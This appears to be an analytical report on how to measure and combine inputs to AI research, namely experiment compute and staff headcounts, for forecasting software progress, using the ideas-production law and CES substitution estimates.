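Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Suppose OpenAI achieved 40% utilisation in its final runs and 20% in everything else. Final runs would then account for 9.6% of its development spending but about 17.5% of its FLOP, and the ratio of experiments to final runs would be 4.7 in FLOP, compared with 9.4 in spending. If a laboratory later raises utilisation in its experiments, its experiment compute grows in FLOP with no extra spending.

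### Are experiments a fixed multiple of training compute?

Forecasters who lack data on experiment compute often assume it is proportional to training compute, as Whitfill and Wu do with a fixed one-third ratio. Experiment compute would then grow at the same rate as training compute, which is much better documented. This is somewhat plausible because laboratories pay for both from the same budget, and larger final runs call for larger trial runs.

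The three breakdowns cannot be used to test the assumption because each covers only about one year. A ratio of nine to one in 2024 is equally compatible with five to one or twenty to one in 2020. Comparing companies does not make up for the missing years, because companies may differ for reasons unrelated to time. For example, a company behind the frontier can copy methods that already work and skip some experiments, which would raise its share of spending on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not.

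Yearly ratios also vary widely. On the midpoint estimate of $390 million, GPT-4.5 accounted for about four-fifths of OpenAI's final-run spending in 2024. Without it, final runs would have made up only about 2% of development compute. If a laboratory trains a very large model every second year, its ratio will fluctuate widely even when its research programme grows steadily.

The clearest evidence against a fixed ratio is GPT-5, whose final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's even though OpenAI's development spending was rising. A forecaster who inferred experiment compute from the size of OpenAI's flagship model would have concluded that research had shrunk. If OpenAI's total spending on final runs stayed at about $500 million in 2025 and its development compute cost the projected $9 billion, its other development spending rose from 9 to 17 times its final-run spending in a single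 year. Nobody has published the actual 2025 figure.

The growth rates do not match well over longer periods either. The training compute of leading models has grown 4 to 5 times a year, while the OpenAI series suggests that development compute has grown about 3.3 times a year. If OpenAI's own training compute had grown 4.5 times a year, in line with the wider trend, final runs would have taken up almost nine times as large a share of its development compute in 2025 as in 2018. More likely, at least one of the growth rates is off, since the training rate covers many companies and the development rate rests on guesses about chips and prices. The data are too rough to show whether this share changed.

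Inferring experiment compute from total development compute is safer than inferring it from the compute used in final training runs. If final runs take 5% to 25% of the total, experiments take 75% to 95%, so the highest estimate is less than 1.3 times the lowest. But those same shares make experiments 3 to 19 times as large as final runs, so an estimate based on final runs is much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues also suspect that a series for development compute is more accurate than one scaled up from training compute.

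This is also the best available evidence on whether experiment compute has grown exponentially. If final runs took half of OpenAI's development compute in 2018 and only a tenth in 2025, experiment compute would have grown by a factor 1.8 times that of the total over those seven years. That adds about 0.08 to a yearly growth rate of roughly 1.2. Even such a large change in the split would hardly alter the trend, so if OpenAI's development compute grew exponentially, its experiment compute very probably did too. No data series for any other laboratory is long enough to tell.

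The split matters more when a forecast also needs training compute. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, effective compute grows at the growth rate of training compute plus r times the growth rate of experiment compute, where r is the returns to research. They replace both growth rates with that of total development compute. This introduces an error of

(experiment share − r × training share) × (training growth − experiment growth)

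The error disappears if the two kinds of compute grow at the same rate or if the first bracket is zero. Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible. But in one of their checks, they assume that final runs take a tenth of development compute. With that share and an r of 0.95, the first bracket is about 0.8, so their simplification depends on the two growth rates being close.

Suppose training compute grows at 1.0 a year and experiment compute at 1.5, so that the total grows at 1.45. The simplified formula then gives a growth rate of 2.83 for effective compute, about 17% above the correct figure of 2.43.

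## How fast has human research labour grown?

Research labour is easier to count than experiment compute, because companies often tell journalists and regulators how many people they employ. Whitfill and colleagues cite growth of 1.6 times a year for OpenAI's staff, about half the yearly multiple for the company's development compute. That figure includes OpenAI employees who don't do research and excludes everyone outside the company. The growth rate depends on both of these choices and on the year the count begins.

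### Published headcounts

Epoch AI's *AI Companies* is a database of staff numbers and other figures from company statements and press reports. Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent employees, but warns that companies don't all measure this in the same way. The database lists 52 staff at OpenAI in 2016. The Information, a technology news site, reported staff counts for several young AI companies in late 2023. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) summarises the published accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary.

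| Company | Period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Yearly factor (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 to February 2023 | 52 | 375 | about 1.35 |
| OpenAI | February to November 2023 | 375 | 770 | about 2.5 |
| OpenAI's British subsidiary | 2024 to 2025 (yearly averages) | 55 | 110 | 2.0 |
| Cohere | January to late 2023 | 150 | 275 | about 2 |
| Anthropic | January 2023 to December 2024 | 85 | 940 | 3.3 |
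| Anthropic | December 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 2.7 |

Each yearly factor is the constant annual multiple that would turn the first count into the second. The top row's factor assumes OpenAI's count of 52 staff dates from mid-2016.

OpenAI's staff grew by about a third a year until early 2023, then doubled in nine months. Ho and Whitfill estimate that it has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year (a growth rate of 0.85) since the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. The figure of 1.6 probably averages a slow period and a fast one, and a single exponential fitted to OpenAI's staff will understate its recent growth.

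Anthropic's percentage headcount growth has slowed, as usually happens when a company starts small. It had 85 employees at the beginning of 2023, so tripling in size required only 170 more people, while tripling from 5,300 would require 10,600 more. The company still adds more people each year than it used to, with the average rising from about 430 a year in 2023 and 2024 to about 2,500 a year since.

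Trends fitted to many counts are less sensitive to the choice of endpoints, but they depend on the source of the counts. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, relied mostly on market-research firms such as PitchBook and RocketReach. It found annual growth factors of 2.0 at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Epoch AI's data gave 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. Some counts were dated only by year, and moving them within the year could change a growth factor by 0.4, so OpenAI's 2.0 might have been 1.6 or 2.4.

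The sources disagree even more about the number of people. The post put OpenAI's staff at about 7,400 in 2025, but on Epoch AI's data the company would not reach that size until July 2027. The lower numbers look more plausible. Journalists reported that OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, so reaching 7,400 by late 2025 would have required more than threefold growth a year, well above the post's own trend. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also cautioned against the higher numbers. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) described OpenAI as still well behind Google DeepMind in staff, and the post put Google DeepMind at about 6,700.

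As with chip utilisation, an overcount distorts the growth rate only if it changes as a share of the total. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the market-research firms do not publish their methods.

### Researchers and other staff

None of these counts is limited to research or technical staff. The count for OpenAI's British subsidiary comes closest, since the subsidiary provides research, development and other services to its American parent. Its average headcount doubled in 2025, and its research and development spending rose 2.4-fold, from £48.2 million to £117.8 million. But it is a small office, and OpenAI may have moved some of its hiring to London.

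In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu had the same difficulty with PitchBook's data, which do not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. They assumed that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant, so that research staff grew at the same rate as total staff. Otherwise, the relationship is

growth rate of research staff = growth rate of all staff + growth rate of the research share

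A falling research share makes the last term negative, and a given fall lowers annual growth more over a shorter period. If researchers made up 80% of OpenAI's staff in 2016 and 40% in 2025, total staff growth of 1.6 times a year would mean research staff growth of about 1.5 times. If Anthropic's research share fell from 60% to 40% between the end of 2024 and September 2026, its research staff grew 2.1 times a year while its total staff grew 2.7 times. These shares are illustrative because neither company publishes them.

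The research share has probably fallen at both companies. OpenAI had little to sell in 2016. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A company with that many paying customers needs sales, legal and support staff. The fall may be modest, however, because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its workforce, rising from $1.4 million to $6.6 million per employee in a year.

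Job titles would only partly solve the problem. Epoch AI analysed job postings at leading laboratories and found growth in technical roles that help clients deploy AI in their businesses. A count of technical staff would include engineers in these roles, even though they do no research on new models. Postings are also a poor guide to the current workforce, because a team with 20 vacancies may be large or may not exist yet.

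Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI counts only Google's main AI division, which leaves out many support staff employed elsewhere in Google, whereas its count for OpenAI includes support staff. After Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, the database counted the combined division, so a headcount series for DeepMind that spans the merger can show a jump even though Google already employed the people. Similarly, if a company replaces outside data contractors with permanent employees, its headcount rises but the amount of work may not.

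### Skill, pay and hours

A headcount gives the same weight to a new graduate and to the inventor of a major training method. Whitfill and Wu list this as a limitation of their model, which treats all labour as equal in quality. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims in its prospectus that the density of talent matters more than the number of people.

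Economists often adjust for skill by weighting workers by their pay, assuming that employers pay more for people who produce more. Anthropic's personnel costs rose by a factor of 3.5, from $489 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Costs also outpaced headcount over a longer period. The company spent more than twice its revenue on personnel in 2023, or at least $82 million, and $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Costs therefore grew at most 4.6 times a year, compared with 3.0 times for headcount from January 2023 to September 2026.

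Pay is a poor measure of research skill in this industry. Almost two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel cost in the third quarter of 2026 was share-based pay, and its value in the accounts depends on what the company's shares are worth. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) notes that OpenAI's valuation rose 70% between October 2025 and March 2026. A grant of the same number of shares would therefore look much more expensive at the end of that period. Accounting rules also affect when companies record this pay. Anthropic expects to record $8.2 billion of share-based pay on the day it lists, including pay for work that employees have already done.

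Competition for staff also raises pay. Altman has said that Meta offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million. A researcher who accepts such an offer does not become many times more productive. Growth in personnel costs therefore probably overstates growth in skill-adjusted labour, but it does not show whether average skill has risen or fallen.

To estimate average wages, Whitfill and Wu took total staff spending from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and from OpenAI's statements for 2016 to 2018, when it was a non-profit, and divided it by headcount. If the headcount used were twice the true number, the estimated wage would be half what it should be. For other companies and years, they used sources such as job postings and salary websites, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. At OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025, wages and salaries made up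 34% of total pay (£87.4 million of about £258 million).

Headcounts are also a poor measure of hours worked. Someone who joins in December counts as a full employee at year-end but has contributed only a few weeks of work. In a company growing steadily at 2.7 times a year, each year-end employee represents only about 0.64 person-years of work during the year. At 1.6 times a year, the figure is 0.80. This difference does not affect the growth rate while growth is steady, but a forecaster who adds up year-end headcounts to estimate the research stock will overstate the total.

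Human headcounts also leave out the work of AI systems, which has become a serious omission. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude has recently written most of that code.

### Papers, authors and conferences

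Counting publications avoids some of these problems, because sales staff rarely write research papers and publication databases cover universities as well as companies. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published each year as one of their measures of research effort. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for papers on deep learning and either natural language processing or computer vision, then compared the counts with estimates of software progress in each field.

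Paper counts partly adjust for differences between researchers, because a productive researcher publishes more. The adjustment is crude, since a paper that introduces a new model design counts the same as one that nobody uses. Much of the work of improving AI models also consists of training them, which paper counts do not measure directly. Laboratories have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so the counts may miss the research that matters most at the frontier. If a growing share of that research stays unpublished, paper counts will understate the growth in effort.

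Counting authors instead of papers comes closer to measuring people, but it treats a student who contributed to one paper as equal to a full-time researcher. Author lists can also lengthen without any increase in the work behind each paper. Attendance at AI conferences is a reasonable sign of interest in the field, but it is the weakest of these measures for estimating a research stock. It includes recruiters and sponsors, and it can change because of travel costs, venue size or the option to attend online.

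Every publication measure depends on which subjects are counted. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a network, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. Counting only language papers leaves out that research, but adding all computer vision papers would include a great deal of work that has never helped language models.

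### Which researchers to count

Spillovers, which are ideas that one group develops and another uses, make it hard to say how much labour contributed to a laboratory's progress. OpenAI's 52 employees in 2016 could draw on decades of academic research, so their own work was a small part of the research stock available to them. If a forecaster counts only OpenAI's employees, the estimated stock starts close to zero and grows very quickly.

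A laboratory's headcount can also grow more slowly than the research effort it benefits from. DeepMind's staff grew by a factor of 1.4 a year in the LessWrong post's data, but its rivals grew faster, and DeepMind can learn from their publications and from the people it hires from them. Hiring between laboratories also distorts the count for a single company, because a researcher who leaves DeepMind for OpenAI raises OpenAI's headcount without adding to the industry's.

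Adding companies together removes that distortion. The growth rate of the total is an average of the companies' growth rates, weighted by size. On the post's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together had about 16,400 staff in 2025. Extending the trends back a year gives about 9,400, so the total grew by a factor of 1.7 in a year. Using the smaller counts implied by Epoch AI's data for OpenAI and Anthropic gives a factor of 1.6.

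The result falls further when the count includes researchers outside these companies. Suppose there are 100,000 of them and their number grows by 10% a year. These invented numbers show how much the result depends on the weight a forecaster gives to outside work.

| Who counts as research labour | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.0 |
| DeepMind | 1.4 |
| All three companies (arithmetic) | 1.7 |
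| All three, plus outsiders at a tenth of the weight (illustration) | 1.4 |
| All three, plus outsiders at full weight (illustration) | 1.2 |

Ho and Whitfill think the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including academia would lower the measured growth of research effort. The same software progress would then have required fewer doublings of effort, which means higher returns to research. They also give a reason to discount work done outside AI companies: a method that succeeds in a university experiment may fail at the scale of a frontier model, and universities can rarely afford to test it at that scale.

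There is no agreed way to set this discount, and its size may have changed. If laboratories publish less than they used to, each one gains less from its rivals' work, and the effort behind its progress grows more slowly than the industry's headcount. Staff who change employers take ideas with them, which partly offsets the loss from reduced publication.

Whose labour to count depends on what the forecaster wants to explain. Estimates of software efficiency usually compare models from many developers, so the matching measure of labour should cover many developers too. Whitfill and colleagues cite growth of 1.6 times a year for OpenAI alone, but the figure is also a reasonable estimate for the total staff of the leading companies up to 2025. It is probably too high for human research labour across the field, because commercial hiring inflates the company totals and the number of outside researchers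 has probably grown more slowly.

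## Why do exponential inputs give an exponential research stock?

A laboratory that doubles its research effort every year also roughly doubles its research stock every year. The same holds for any other steady growth rate, because the running total of an exponentially growing flow eventually grows as fast as the flow. The ideas-production law links this total to software efficiency and also gives the time the stock takes to respond when growth in compute or hiring changes.

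### From the law to the stock

Epoch AI writes the law with a constant θ (theta), which sets the overall pace of progress:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Software efficiency, A, appears on both sides, which makes the equation hard to use directly. Multiplying both sides by β · A^(β−1) removes it from the right-hand side:

β · A^(β−1) · dA/dt = βθ · E^λ

By the chain rule of calculus, the left-hand side is the rate at which A^β changes. That rate now depends only on current effort. Let R be a running total that rises by E^λ a year, and choose its starting value so that A^β = βθR on the first day. The two quantities then rise together, so at every later date

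A = (βθR)^(1/β)

Software efficiency is therefore a power of R, and it grows at R's growth rate divided by β. R is the research stock when λ is 1, and the stock discounted for crowding when λ is below 1.

### Steady growth in effort

Suppose effort starts at E₀ and grows at a constant rate g. Each year's addition to R then grows at λg, and adding up the contributions gives

R(t) = R₀ + E₀^λ · (e^(λgt) − 1) / (λg)

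The starting stock, R₀, is constant while the exponential term keeps growing, so the exponential term eventually makes up nearly all of R. R's growth rate therefore approaches λg whatever the starting stock, and software efficiency's growth rate approaches (λ/β)g, which is r times the growth rate of effort.

If the starting stock R₀ equals E₀^λ/(λg), growth is exactly exponential from the start. A smaller starting stock grows faster than λg at first, and a larger one grows more slowly. The table gives the stock's yearly growth rate for a laboratory whose effort starts at 1 unit a year and grows at 0.77, with λ at 1.

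| Years since the start | Starting stock of 0 | Starting stock of 1.3 units | Starting stock of 13 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

A laboratory that starts with no research stock gets close to the steady growth rate within about three years. One that inherits ten times the steady-growth stock takes about eight years, because its new work is small compared with its existing stock.

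### Combining compute and labour

The derivation needs a single number for effort, but research uses both compute and labour. The simplest way to combine them, though not necessarily the right one, is

E = compute^(1−α) · labour^α

where α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. Because the two terms multiply, their growth rates add in proportion to their weights. Whitfill and colleagues use this formula in an appendix, with an α of about 0.67 from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI. If compute grows 4 times a year and labour 1.6 times, effort grows at

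0.33 × 1.386 + 0.67 × 0.470 = 0.77

or about 2.2 times a year, which is a doubling every 11 months. Compute has only a third of the weight but supplies about 60% of the growth, because it grows three times as fast as labour. With λ at 1, the research stock also settles at 0.77. Whitfill and colleagues take r to be about 0.95, so software efficiency would grow at 0.73, or 2.1 times a year.

The growth rate of four times a year is for training compute. OpenAI's development compute has grown about 3.3 times a year, and using that rate instead lowers the growth of effort only to 0.71. The assumption about staff matters more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of 2.3 to 2.4 times a year in laboratories' staff since the release of ChatGPT, and uses this figure for research inputs with no term for compute.

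Other forecasters give labour less weight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and it gives labour a weight between 0.12 and 0.35. These are educated guesses, and the model then adds the help that researchers get from AI. In a rough calibration, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute both triple every year, so effort also triples, whatever the weights.

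| Compute, multiple per year | Labour, multiple per year | Weight on labour | Growth rate of effort | Effort, multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| not used | 2.3 to 2.4 | 1 | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| 2.6 | 2 | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 2.4 to 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | any | 1.10 | 3.0 |

The stock grows exponentially in every row, but at different rates. Over five years of steady growth, the stock in the last row grows about seven times as much as the stock in the first.

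### When growth in effort changes

The growth rate of R, written n, is the current addition divided by the total so far, or E^λ/R. The numerator grows at λg and the denominator at n, so n itself grows at the difference between them:

dn/dt = n(λg − n)

With λ at 1, this is n(g − n), so n falls when it is above g, rises when it is below g, and stops changing when the two are equal. Cunningham and colleagues derive an equivalent equation for the growth rate of software efficiency.

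Suppose a laboratory's effort has grown at 0.77 for many years and its growth rate suddenly halves to 0.385.

| Years after the change | Growth rate of the stock | Effort, as a share of its old trend | Stock, as a share of its old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 68% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 46% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 32% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 15% | 27% |

After a year, the laboratory is doing about a third less research than its old trend implied, but its research stock is only 10% below its old trend. With r near 1, software efficiency would also be about 10% below trend. That shortfall is far too small to detect with current estimates of software progress, so a forecaster who watches only capabilities would notice the slowdown late.

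The stock's growth rate adjusts sooner when growth in effort speeds up than when it slows down, because faster-growing effort outweighs the existing stock sooner. If growth in effort doubles from 0.77 to 1.54, the stock's growth rate gets halfway to its new value in about nine months, compared with 13 months if growth in effort halves.

If effort stops growing, the stock rises linearly. Its growth rate falls from 0.77 to 0.44 after one year, 0.30 after two and 0.16 after five. Software efficiency also rises linearly if λ and β are both 1. If β is 0.5 instead, efficiency rises with the square of the stock, so it gains more each year in absolute terms, but its percentage growth still falls.

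The stock does not smooth a sudden cut in the amount of effort in the same way. If the laboratory halves its effort overnight, with λ at 1, the stock's growth rate, n, also halves overnight, because n is current effort divided by the stock. If effort then resumes its old growth rate, n climbs back to 0.77, but the stock ends up permanently about 11 months behind its old trend.

### How long the adjustment takes

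Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment in their forecasts. They argue that compute is growing so quickly that the half-life of convergence is "on the order of months". The half-life is the time it takes for half of the remaining gap between n and its new steady value to close. Near that value, it is

half-life = 0.693 / (λg)

which is also the doubling time of E^λ.

| Growth in effort after the change | Half-life if λ is 1 | Half-life if λ is 0.5 |
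|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3.3 times a year | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2.2 times a year | 11 months | 22 months |
| 1.5 times a year | about 2 years | about 3½ years |
| 1.1 times a year | about 7 years | about 15 years |

The claim holds for the case Whitfill and colleagues had in mind, where effort consists only of experiment compute and grows by a factor of 3 to 4 each year. Adding labour or using a λ well below 1 lengthens the half-life to nearly a year. In general, the half-life is shorter than a year only if E^λ more than doubles every year.

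The half-life also gets longer when growth slows, which is the case that matters to a forecaster of slowdowns. Halving the growth rate doubles the half-life, whereas Whitfill and colleagues expect a slowdown to lengthen it only slightly. If growth in compute-only effort slows from fourfold a year to twofold, the half-life rises from 6 months to 12. Their model also assumes that new compute produces better models immediately. In practice, a laboratory needs time to run the experiments and train a model with the results, which adds to the delay.

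Even a quick adjustment has a lasting effect on the stock's size. If a forecaster switches the stock to its new growth rate on the day that effort slows, the forecast will eventually be too low by a factor of the old growth rate divided by the new one, which is 2 if growth halves. In the example where growth slows from 0.77 to 0.385, the stock takes 22 months to double at the new rate, so the forecast would date each later level of the stock up to 22 months too late. The error in a forecast of effective compute is proportionally smaller, because training compute contributes to effective compute directly and any slowdown in it shows immediately.

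The lag can also bias estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of effort. They note that this is exact only on a balanced growth path, where both rates are constant. If growth in effort halved from 0.77, the software growth rate one year later would still reflect the old trend, and dividing it by the new growth rate of effort would give 1.5 times the true r. If growth in effort sped up instead, the estimate would be too low.

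The speed-up in OpenAI's hiring after the release of ChatGPT provides a rough test of how much the lag matters. If compute grew 4 times a year throughout and α is 0.67, growth in effort rose from about 0.66 to 1.03 when staff growth rose from about 1.35 to 2.3 times a year. With λ at 1, the stock's growth rate would have reached 0.86 after one year and 1.00 after three. The adjustment would have been almost complete by late 2025, so the lag causes little error in recent data, much less than the uncertainty about who counts as a researcher.

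### The unknown starting stock

Nobody has a record of all the research that preceded a given data series, but steady growth limits how much this gap matters. The stock equals E^λ/(λg), so if λ is 1 and effort E grows at a rate g of 0.77 per year, all past research amounts to 1.3 years of work at the current pace. About 90% of it comes from the last three years, and less than 0.1% is more than ten years old. A forecaster could therefore badly misestimate the research of the early 2010s without much effect on the current total.

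Past work matters more under a broader definition of effort. If the count includes university researchers and total effort grows by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the stock equals about 5.5 years of work at the current rate, and 58% of it is more than three years old. Errors in the stock's starting value then persist for much longer.

Forecasters can infer the starting stock instead of counting it. The growth rate of R is β times the growth rate of software efficiency, so

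R₀ = E₀^λ / (β × growth rate of A at the start)

If β and λ are both 1 and software efficiency was growing at 0.4 a year when the series began, the starting stock equalled 2.5 years of effort at that year's rate. The calculation requires an estimate of β and a measured rate of software progress at one date, and both are uncertain. It also assumes that the law is correct, so the inferred stock cannot be used as evidence for it.

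### Does old research lose its value?

Economic models of physical capital subtract a fraction of the stock each year because machines wear out. The ideas-production law has no such term, so under it software efficiency never falls, and a discovery from 2015 counts as much as one from last month.

Some research clearly does lose value. A researcher may leave a company without having written down what she learned, or a new model design may make years of work on the old one irrelevant. If the stock loses a constant fraction δ (delta) a year, the equation becomes

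dR/dt = E^λ − δR

Depreciation makes the stock smaller, but under steady growth in effort R still ends up growing at λg. With effort growing at 0.77, λ at 1 and δ at 0.2, the stock is worth 1.03 years of current effort, compared with 1.30 without depreciation. It also adjusts a little faster, with a half-life of about nine months instead of 11, because old research depreciates as well as being outgrown by new research.

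Depreciation matters much more once effort stops growing. Without it, the stock keeps rising in a straight line indefinitely. With δ at 0.2, the stock levels off at five years' worth of effort, and progress stops even though the laboratory's effort stays constant. The value of 0.2 is only illustrative, and the true value would be very hard to estimate from a period of rapid growth, because almost all of the stock is then too recent to have depreciated much.

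Old research can also gain value. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the Transformer helps large training runs much more than small ones, so the research behind it became more valuable once laboratories could afford larger models. A fixed δ cannot represent this, because the value of the research depends on training compute as well as age.

More fundamentally, a single total may leave out which kinds of ideas researchers have already found. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), the state of knowledge is a combination of the low-hanging (easy) and high-hanging (hard) ideas already picked. Its example is a hypothetical field that has used 10,000 person-years to make its software perhaps 10,000 times as efficient. Under the ideas-production law with λ at 1, another 10,000 person-years would double the stock and multiply efficiency by 2^r,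 however the field spent the first 10,000. In the apple-picking model, the gain also depends on which ideas remain. Two fields with equal stocks could have very different prospects if one had exhausted its easy ideas and the other had spent its time on hard ones.

### A calibration based on compute alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies whether two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. In its model, compute doubles every six months, the same 4-fold annual growth as in the worked example. Research capacity is research compute raised to the power 0.5, so a country needs four times the compute to double its pace of research. Capacity therefore doubles every 12 months, at a continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year, half that of compute. Gan assumes these values for a scenario rather than estimating them from data.

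Research capacity in this model is a flow, equivalent to E^λ with compute as the only input and λ at 0.5. Accumulated over time, it gives a discounted stock whose growth also tends towards 0.69 a year. But Gan does not use the ideas-production law to turn this stock into capability. More capable models speed up research in the scenario, so each unit of research produces more progress as capability rises. At full speed, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. The first half of that gain on Gan's capability index uses about three-quarters of the accumulated research, and the second half uses the rest.

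During the pause, both countries stop capability research, so their research stocks stay constant, but their compute keeps growing. After 12 months, a country that secretly resumed would add to its stock twice as fast as it could have at the start. In the calibration, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that was still pausing if it broke the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months if it did so after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The catch-up time falls by less than half in the first year partly because the country initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, which spread at a rate that does not depend on its own compute.

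The growth rate of 0.69 in this scenario is close to the 0.77 in the worked example, but the two have different causes. Research capacity grows more slowly than compute in Gan's model because extra compute has diminishing returns, while effort grows more slowly than compute in the worked example because labour grows slowly. If compute growth fell from a factor of 4 a year to a factor of 2, the growth rate of research capacity would halve to 0.35, but effort in the worked example would still grow at 0.54 as long as labour kept growing at its old rate.

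## Can compute and labour be combined into one measure of effort?

Over the past decade, AI companies' compute has grown much faster than their staff, so the estimated growth of research effort depends heavily on how a forecaster combines the two. The formula compute^(1−α) · labour^α fixes how easily each input can replace the other, while a more general formula lets the forecaster vary this. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily the inputs replace each other from the records of four laboratories, but got opposite answers depending on whether they measured compute in FLOP or in experiments.

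### The constant-elasticity function

Economists often combine inputs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For experiment compute K and labour L, it gives research effort as

E = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the total. As σ approaches 1, the function converges to the simpler formula.

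Suppose a laboratory increases its labour tenfold and leaves its compute unchanged, and the two inputs start with equal weight. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times its old level. Adding more labour shrinks the second term towards zero, so effort stays below twice its old level.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
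|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour has little effect on a combined measure of effort when the inputs change slightly, but a very large effect when they change a lot. Both inputs to AI research have grown by large and very unequal factors, so a forecaster can't ignore the elasticity.

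Elasticity estimates from other industries mostly fall below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87, including roughly 0.7 for American manufacturing. It argues against applying these numbers directly to AI, partly because they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and partly because they usually measure what happens within a year or so, before companies can reorganise around the input they have more of. Forethought guesses that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1.

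### Estimating the elasticity from prices

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* attempts a direct estimate. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The size of this response reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with an elasticity of 1 will use ten times as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 2 it will use 100 times as much, and with 0.5 only about three times.

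The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the stated dates account for only 25. Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental price of the chips each company was probably using at the time by the chips' speed. They calculated training compute by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released in a year. If a company released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure. The regression gives every company its own baseline, so the estimate depends only on changes within companies.

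They ran the regression once with compute measured in FLOP and once with it measured in near-frontier experiments, whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest current training run. The table gives the estimated elasticities, with standard errors that account for uncertainty in the data.

| Data used | Compute in FLOP | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (± 0.66) | −0.10 (± 0.42) |
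| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (± 0.63) | −0.77 (± 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (± 0.45) | −0.13 (± 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (± 0.81) | −0.01 (± 0.42) |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 (± 0.12) | −0.13 (± 0.16) |

An elasticity of substitution of 2.58 would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model does not allow negative values. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, and hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

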